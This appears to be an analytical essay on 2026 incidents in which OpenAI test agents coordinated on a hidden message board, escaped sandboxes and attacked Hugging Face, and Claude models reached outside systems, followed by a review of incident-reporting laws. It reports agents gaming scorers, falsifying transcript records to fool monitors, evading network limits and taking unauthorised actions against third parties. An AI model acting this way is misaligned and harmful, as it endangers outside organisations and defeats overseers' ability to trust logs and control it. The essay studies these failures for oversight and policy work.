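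OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the evidence. During the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

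The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, extra evidence showed that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing afterwards that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the work had ended after two days, the team would probably have published a noticeably different account.

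Even the larger set of transcripts covers only the agents that used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. That figure can't be used to predict what the other agents would have done if they had found the board, because those that found it usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat.

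The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had locked it away. With access to it, they could have restarted an agent from the middle of its transcript, given it a task it could solve and seen whether it still joined the attack. Without such experiments, they could describe what the agents did and wrote, but they had only indirect evidence about which conditions had influenced the agents' behavior.

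OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing were affected by knowing that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, though they stand by their main claims. The Swedish investigators who softened their recommendations did so because they wanted the recipients to accept them. Wijk's team made no recommendations, so it didn't have that reason to be gentle, but it still depended on the company's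 goodwill for access.

### Unreliable analysts and altered records

Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, for most of the analysis. According to Wijk and colleagues, the investigators' agents wrote well over a thousand pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings, and they made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time.

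The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reviewing. The investigators worried that the resulting anecdotes made the reviewed agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their teamwork more impressive. The investigators noticed no case of the analysis agents deliberately misleading them, but couldn't rule it out.

Consistent bias does more damage here than random error. If an analyst misreads one transcript in twenty at random, many of the errors will cancel out in a large sample. But if it always interprets doubtful cases charitably, the team will underestimate deception no matter how many transcripts it has. The investigators spot-checked the work by hand. They also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant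 activity on the board. The tracing is good evidence that few important agents were missing, but it does little to show that the analysts interpreted the transcripts correctly.

The agents had also altered some of the evidence. Many expected the program that scored their work to check their transcripts for cheating, and at least 20% wrote in their reasoning about tampering with the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the team evaluated, contain a false command or a false result. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for more extensive ones and found none, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice, so 7% is a minimum. Unlike a flight crew, who can't rewrite the flight recorder during the flight, the agents had been able to change the records that the investigators relied on.

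In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. However, the outside team reports altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different copy of the record, but neither report explains the discrepancy, which matters because OpenAI's remedies rely heavily on monitoring what agents write and do.

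The two groups had no chance to resolve this in their published reports. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. However, OpenAI (2026) said in a July 29 update to its first disclosure that the outside assessment would inform its own technical report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent inquiries would be.

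The investigations differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already had a way to produce the correct flag, and that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, so that a flag obtained by cheating would look legitimate. OpenAI's shorter summary partly supports this, stating that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

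The explanation for the agents' behavior affects the choice of remedy. If they were looking for answers, OpenAI could reduce the risk of a repeat by making the answers harder to find. That would do much less to stop agents that had the answers and were trying to disguise how they got them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a simpler example, in which a model deletes code that monitors its actions. If the model was confused, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately evading oversight, it would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

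### Matching OpenAI's remedies to its causes

OpenAI's report presents lessons for security, then lessons for alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend), and then a plan of action. Some of the lessons already contain the remedy, even though the plan comes later. For example, OpenAI writes that the incident "underscored the need for expansion of CoT monitoring", where CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The underlying finding is that OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests, which OpenAI states more neutrally elsewhere.

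The table lists the main causes OpenAI reported alongside the remedies it announced. Several of the remedies concern reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model receives a reward when its work succeeds.

| Cause OpenAI reported | Remedy it announced | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through shared internal services | Stricter isolation of networks, computers and shared services | Sandboxes and network limits |
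| Monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools | The monitors, on many large training runs and most internal coding work |
| Training rewarded cheating and probing of systems | Wider use of graders that judge how an agent did a task; thresholds for intervening in training | Many of the methods, already in development |
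| Agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible | Rewards for stopping safely or asking for clarification | Some graders that do this |
| Agents adopted goals from other agents | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | Training in working with other agents |
| The tests lacked safeguards that customers' products have | Network, prompt, monitoring and review restrictions on work that restarts | The safeguards, in its products |
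| Staff did not act on early warnings soon enough | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who responds and who can stop a run | An incident response plan |

Every row has an entry in the last column, and OpenAI says that many of its alignment methods were in development well before the incident. Some of the Swedish investigators likewise said that reports added support for fixes an organisation was already considering. This doesn't count much against the remedies. If a company has working monitors but didn't use them on a dangerous test, extending them to such tests is an obvious and probably sensible response.

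OpenAI also checked some of the remedies against the incident. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on this incident and may do worse on the next.

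An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This new rule addresses the June decision more directly than the monitoring does.

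In another test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. The missing safeguards therefore probably made a large difference. But OpenAI ran these tests without them to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Restoring them all could spoil that measurement, which may be why most of the security plan concerns containing the test more securely.

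### Causes that got little or no remedy

OpenAI staff searched old training runs and found that agents had received rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common during one run that contributed to the main model. The remedies in the table respond to these findings, but OpenAI published no results showing how much the new training reduces the behaviour.

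OpenAI's plan also sets no limit on a model's persistence, the length of its reasoning, or the number of agents in a test. The company had trained the main model to be highly persistent, launched tens of thousands of agents, and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The report connects persistence and long reasoning with the misbehaviour. There may be good reasons for not setting limits, since OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex tasks and a short test might miss what a model can do with more time. Readers can't tell whether the company considered such limits.

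Broken tasks are a similar case. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The outside team cites an estimate by the test's developers that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer didn't check how an agent got the flag. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym after the incident, but it says the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. Its main remedy is to reward agents for stopping when they meet a broken task.

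OpenAI explains least about the decisions its staff made before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed one agent using the message board and others gaining forbidden internet access. On July 4, heavy agent traffic knocked out the shared service. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again by another route and set up a new message board.

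The July repair seems to have stopped at a cause the responders could readily fix. They had a broken service and a known software fault, and they fixed both within two days. Finding out why so many agents were using the service to talk to each other would have taken longer and led to training and test design, which a security team can't change alone. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't realise that the message board existed or that the communication mattered. The report does not explain why the people who had seen it in May and June hadn't told them.

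OpenAI writes in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it writes "should have". It is still reviewing how its processes and working practices affected the response, which means it announced new escalation rules before it had finished finding out why escalation failed. Clearer rules about whom to call are a reasonable first step whatever the review finds, but they wouldn't be enough if, for example, staff had stayed quiet because they expected managers to resist delaying the tests.

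### METR's proposed check on remedies

A month earlier, on July 28, METR had described a more ambitious kind of investigation in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions.

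A full investigation would establish what the agents did, look for the origins of the behaviour in training, and assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, researchers would train models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

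Under METR's proposal, the company, whose engineers know the systems best, would choose its remedies, and outsiders with no remedies of their own to defend would check whether the chosen ones address the causes. None of the official bodies in the previous sections divides the work quite this way, and coroners' reports get no such check.

The August investigation covered most of the first part of METR's list and left out the rest. Because its scope was narrow, the public had a detailed account within about six weeks of the attack. But nobody outside OpenAI and its advisers has published a test of whether the company's remedies address the causes of the attack. An independent team could test the new training by giving impossible tasks to models trained with and without it and counting how often each stops safely. For the results to be convincing, the tasks would have to be ones that OpenAI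 had not used in training.

Jackson and Ford praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and called the three researchers some of the most respected in their field. But they objected that the company decided who investigated and what they saw, and would decide what to do about the findings. They acknowledged that some of the limits might have legitimate reasons. Cotra, one of the investigators, said afterwards that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering to share data or invite outsiders in. Legislators have also taken up this question. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that, according to security specialists, OpenAI had left open which controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

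OpenAI concedes part of the criticism by listing weak escalation among the causes, and says its continuing review will lead to further changes. It also says that an internal group of safety leaders and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the investigation and the remedies. The board committee provides some oversight because it can challenge managers, but it belongs to the organisation responsible for the incident. Unlike METR and Redwood, neither group has published an account of what it checked.

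### The September incident and pause

By the time OpenAI published its report, it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Some research then resumed under the new controls.

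In late September OpenAI paused work again. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to September 20, when an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

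The September incident shows that OpenAI's internet restrictions were still incomplete for at least one training run, but not necessarily that OpenAI chose the wrong remedies in August. Many of the remedies were unfinished when OpenAI announced them, and the August report repeatedly describes tools as in development. If the training run did not yet have the new network controls, the incident is evidence of slow progress, and the choice of controls may have been sound. If the pause was mainly a response to events earlier in the summer, it is even weaker evidence against remedies that came later.

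A good remedy can also fail sometimes. Suppose agents would escape an average of ten times a month without new controls, and the controls prevent 90% of the escapes. An average of one escape a month would remain, and if escapes happen independently, about 63% of months would have at least one. An observer who heard only about the remaining escape could not know that the controls had prevented nine others. Better detection can also make the record look worse for a while, as it can with hospital incident reports.

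The pause also does not show that the remedies failed. The company stopped training after one agent contacted a chatbot, which may mean it had become more cautious since June, when staff let a run continue after finding a message board. To judge the August remedies, an investigator would need to know which controls applied to the September run, which failed, how quickly the monitors raised an alert and whether the agent had received the new training.

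### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

The AI company Anthropic carried out a similar investigation that summer, and its explanation changed. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company described the incidents at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation.

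The easy remedy under that diagnosis is to disconnect the tests from the internet, but Anthropic did more. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, the company described wider monitoring and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) also lists stricter controls on training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests.

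In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation. It now thought that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, discounting strong evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing its tasks. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The new account also added an incident from January, which came from a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

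Anthropic changed its mind partly because it could run experiments that METR and Redwood couldn't run on OpenAI's main model. It restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, from points in the middle of its transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had acted only because it honestly mistook the environment for a simulation, the clearer evidence should have made more difference.

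Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. So the misconfiguration was a real cause with a ready fix. Anthropic found the second problem, biased reasoning, because it kept investigating after it had that fix, but it could not find a single root cause for the reasoning. In a simulation of the worst case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, but it is cautious about how far the results apply outside a simulation.

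Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the old incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. The July diagnosis would have given the company little reason to look for this weakness, since if those claims were an honest mistake, a monitor that accepted them only made the same mistake. Biased reasoning, however, is one of the things the monitor is supposed to catch.

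Anthropic reached these conclusions about its own models, but it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It will have much more time than the six days its researchers spent at OpenAI, and a better chance of noticing if Anthropic's second diagnosis also needs correcting.

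## AI incident rules and the proposals that followed the 2026 incidents

METR can investigate Anthropic's incidents because Anthropic agreed, and OpenAI decided how much its outside investigators could see. A law could take such decisions away from the companies, but the AI laws passed by July 2026 mostly require developers to report incidents to the government. They include much less about who must find the cause, who must propose a remedy, and whether anyone checks that the remedy fits the cause.

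### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority. In the report, the developer must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to include a cause or a remedy.

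The reporting threshold is also high. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the category for models that deceive their developers excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it doesn't cover any of the 2026 incidents.

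The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice under the Act also asks for a root cause analysis. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. However, GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

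| Rule or proposal | Who establishes the cause | Who proposes the remedy | Who checks that they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The report need not give a cause | The report need not give a remedy | Nobody has to |
| EU AI Act and its code | The developer | The developer | The AI Office can ask questions, but no independent investigation is required |
| US guidance of October 2026 (voluntary) | The developer | The developer | The developer, with advice to use outside auditors |
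| GovAI's proposal | Independent investigators, if the incident is serious enough | The developer | Someone follows up on whether the developer made the changes |

### The October guidance

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them in detail. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The official term is "SI control incident", because President Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), an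 event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The agents' use of a secret message board at OpenAI would therefore probably qualify, even if they had never attacked Hugging Face.

Under the main definition, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. This excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. A company may not know whether an action was uninstructed until it has investigated, so it would be safer to treat every such event as a control incident at first and reclassify it later if necessary.

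After an incident, the company should preserve the model and its logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause. It should also look at similar agents, in case they took part or could get past the same controls. Before restarting, it should rebuild the affected systems and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions. It should then record its decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write an after-action report. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that runs should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

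Replaying the incident tests the remedy, and none of the laws above requires such a test. But the replay covers only one sequence of events and may reveal little about the cause. Suppose an agent escapes through a particular server because its training rewarded it for getting around obstacles. If the company blocks that server, the remedy will pass the replay, but the agent will still be inclined to look for another way out, as OpenAI's agents did after the July repair. To test the cause as well, a company could give the agent different obstacles, as Anthropic did when it edited the evidence its model saw.

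Some of the practices apply to problems that the investigators at OpenAI ran into. The guidance recommends logs that agents can't tamper with, and some of OpenAI's agents had tampered with logs. It also advises companies to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check the analysis with models from a different family. The outside team had relied on a model closely related to the agents it was studying.

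Fear of lawsuits could weaken the after-action reports. The National Law Review article advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can keep the results confidential in court. That protects the company, but it may hide the causes of an incident from people who could judge whether the remedy addresses them. Hoefer sees the same tension, because a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. Aviation investigators deal with this by keeping blame out of their recommendations. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly.

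The guidance also contains little about the organisations that agents attack. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The companies were often slow to notice or to tell anyone. For example, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Victims' logs can help investigators find causes because the agent usually can't reach them, whereas it may be able to alter the records of its own run.

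### GovAI's plan for independent investigations

GovAI makes seven recommendations. It recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Governments would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases and better ways to identify which agent did what, specify which data developers must keep, and offer the safe harbor. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would follow up to make sure they made the changes and that the rest of the industry learned the lessons.

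Under GovAI's plan, outsiders would find the causes of serious incidents and near misses, and the developer would choose the remedies. The developer would still do both for all other incidents. The plan is close to the one METR published in July, but METR wanted outsiders to assess whether the planned remedies would address the root causes, while GovAI recommends making sure that developers implement them. This difference could matter a great deal, because a developer could carry out every planned change without addressing the root causes. The follow-up would be more useful if the investigators also had to say, before any work began, whether each change dealt with a cause they had found.

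Companies disagree with GovAI about near misses. In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that the largest developers set up, argued that voluntary channels are generally better suited to minor incidents and early warning signs. This argument has some merit, since English health organisations complained of being overwhelmed by recommendations, and an AI regulator that received every odd log entry might miss the important ones. But a voluntary channel relies on developers to decide which warnings are worth passing on, and OpenAI's staff misjudged theirs.

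Under a duty to report near misses, OpenAI might have had to alert officials before the Hugging Face attack. On June 27 a security alert led its staff to agents that were using the message board. If that had counted as a near miss, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, during the attack, and New York's 72-hour deadline on June 30, eleven days before it began. If the clock had started in late May, when an internal team first noticed the message board, both deadlines would have fallen before the attack. A report would have helped only if staff had recognised the near miss and an official had read the report and acted in time.

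### Earlier proposals for investigating AI incidents

Researchers had been asking for most of these measures for two years. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) drew on reporting systems in other fields to propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the brief, noted that the United States then had no significant legislative initiative for such a policy. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience urged the government to collect AI incident reports and investigate the root causes of major incidents.

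The 2025 proposals were more detailed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups: the system itself, its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction), and errors in the agent's reasoning (such as misunderstanding a request). It lists the logs and documents an investigator would need to tell these apart, and recommends that developers keep them and hand them over on request. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data addresses the same need. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats what happens after a report arrives as a separate design question, alongside others such as who reports and whether reporters can stay anonymous.

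*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) set out a mandatory system for incidents that happen after a company has put a model into use. It would probably not have covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because that attack began in a test.

### Old measures and new findings

If the incidents produced the policies, at least some of the policies should be new. After July, people with different concerns called for changes. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said in an Indian Express article that companies should have to report incidents and containment failures. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose policy director appears in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), supports mandatory audits of all developers of the most advanced models.

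Other proposals would give the government powers over AI development itself. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, argued in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now.

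The table sets each measure beside an earlier proposal, which need not be the first.

| Measure | Who urged it after July 2026 | An earlier proposal | Finding that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Guidance from the NSA and allied agencies, before July 2026 | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| Mandatory reporting | Subramanyam, GovAI | Dixon and Frase, March 2024 | Staff saw warnings in May and June and did not act on them soon enough |
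| Outside audits | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Agents got out through shared services that OpenAI thought were safe to leave connected |
| Embedded evaluators | Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act | Government tests of unreleased models, agreed in May 2026 (a looser form) | OpenAI decided what outside investigators saw |
| Shutdown powers | Lieu and Moran | SB 1047, 2024 | Staff let a test continue after an alert |
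| A slower pace | Christiano | Open letter calling for a six-month pause, March 2023 | OpenAI could not ensure that every training task had a proper solution |

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, contained half the measures in the table. It would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down, to hire outside auditors and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced in Congress on June 25, two days before the alert at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators may be the newest idea, but Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let a federal centre test their models before release (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The immediate worry then was Anthropic's Mythos model.

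The findings support some of these measures much better than others. The case for monitoring is the strongest, because OpenAI has at least tested its current monitors against the incident. The case for mandatory reporting is reasonable if it covers near misses during tests. An auditor might have noticed the shared services, but OpenAI's own engineers missed a second route when they were looking for one.

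The case for shutdown powers is weaker than the attack makes it seem. OpenAI could stop its tests and did so several times. In June it let one continue because staff thought there was no need to stop it, and an official would have had to know more than they did to order a shutdown. A shutdown power would therefore have been useful in June only if combined with a reporting duty. It could matter more in a future incident if a company understands the danger and refuses to stop.

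The findings are only indirect evidence on whether AI development should slow down. With more time, a company might have repaired the impossible tasks, extended its monitors to all tests and followed up the warnings in May, or it might have spent the time on other things. People who want development to slow down mostly base their argument on what much more capable systems could do, and one attack by present systems can't settle that.

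### An occasion for old proposals, or a confirmed prediction

A critic could say that the incidents gave people an opportunity to promote what they already wanted, much as the explosion of TWA Flight 800 did for supporters of bomb detection. The Kill Switch Act fits this reading well, since its sponsors introduced it a month before either investigation reported. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The attack began inside such a test, mostly with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that drew attention to it. A lawyer could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face.

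The other reading is that supporters had these proposals ready because they expected incidents like these. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had urged governments to prepare for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. On this reading, the proposals shouldn't be discounted because they came before the incidents.

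An incident supports one view over another to the extent that it was more likely under that view. Suppose someone in early 2026 thought it equally likely that agents under pressure would break out of their limits often or only in rare accidents. If an incident like this one had a 60% chance of happening within the year under the first view and a 20% chance under the second, it should raise confidence in the first from 50% to 75%. If the chance under the second view was instead 50%, because tests with weak isolation and reduced safeguards were likely to go wrong anyway, confidence should rise only to about 55%. Warnings that something "could" happen don't provide such probabilities, since they would also have been consistent with a year without such an incident.

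Experts also disagree about what the incident showed. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempt by AI systems to take power, though the agents had no ambition to take over and showed no sign of seeing people as obstacles. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to words such as "rogue". She thinks the agents did a task they were given, with faulty rewards and a sandbox whose limits few people understand. Christiano's account supports slowing down, while Khlaaf's supports better engineering. She has argued that AI companies ignore established safety practices from other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation.

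These accounts lead to partly different predictions. Christiano says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If Khlaaf is right, correcting the rewards and the isolation should presumably remove most of the problem. Researchers could train models with and without the corrected rewards, give them new impossible tasks, and check for both obvious and hidden cheating. If the models trained with corrected rewards honestly gave up on the tasks, that would count against Christiano's view, although he could still argue that later models will behave differently.

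Drafts of the proposals can also show whether supporters learned from the incidents, because the text should have changed where the findings exposed a mistake. GovAI's brief does well on this test, because it proposes reporting incidents during training and testing and improving the identification of agents, which both address difficulties that arose that summer. The October guidance does fairly well, because several of its details suit what investigators found after the attack, although its framework is older. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the guidance to NIST's existing advice on cybersecurity incidents, the White House's AI plan of July 2025 and a workshop in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon's slides from that workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), already quoted the plan's instruction to fit AI into existing incident response. Comparing the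 May drafts with the October text would show which details were new.

The Kill Switch Act does worse so far. If its sponsors amend it to cover tests and unreleased models, that will suggest the findings mattered to them. The revised FRONTIER Act, another House bill, is harder to judge. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's author planned to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The summer's events support expanding incident reporting. The audits may be wise, but they need separate evidence because AI systems building their successors played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

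Both readings can be right, and the balance between them differs by measure. The investigations produced findings that make the case for monitoring and for reporting test incidents stronger than it was in June. They mostly brought attention, rather than new findings, to the proposals for shutdown powers and a slower pace. Supporters of either proposal could strengthen their case by saying in advance what future incident, or what absence of incidents, would count against it.

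### Where the bills and the task force stand

Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by early December 2026. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but AP notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

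Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Lieu wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the session ends.

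Anthropic has also circulated a bill, based on a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. The government could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. None of the disclosed incidents caused harm on that scale. Anthropic has expertise in the risks, but it would be subject to the law it is drafting, so it also has an interest in where the threshold is set.

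More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus also intends to assess the causes when an AI system fails and inform Congress's response. The same group would then assess failures and help write the laws, and its members already have bills to promote. The arrangement would be more convincing if the caucus relied on someone else's findings about the cause.

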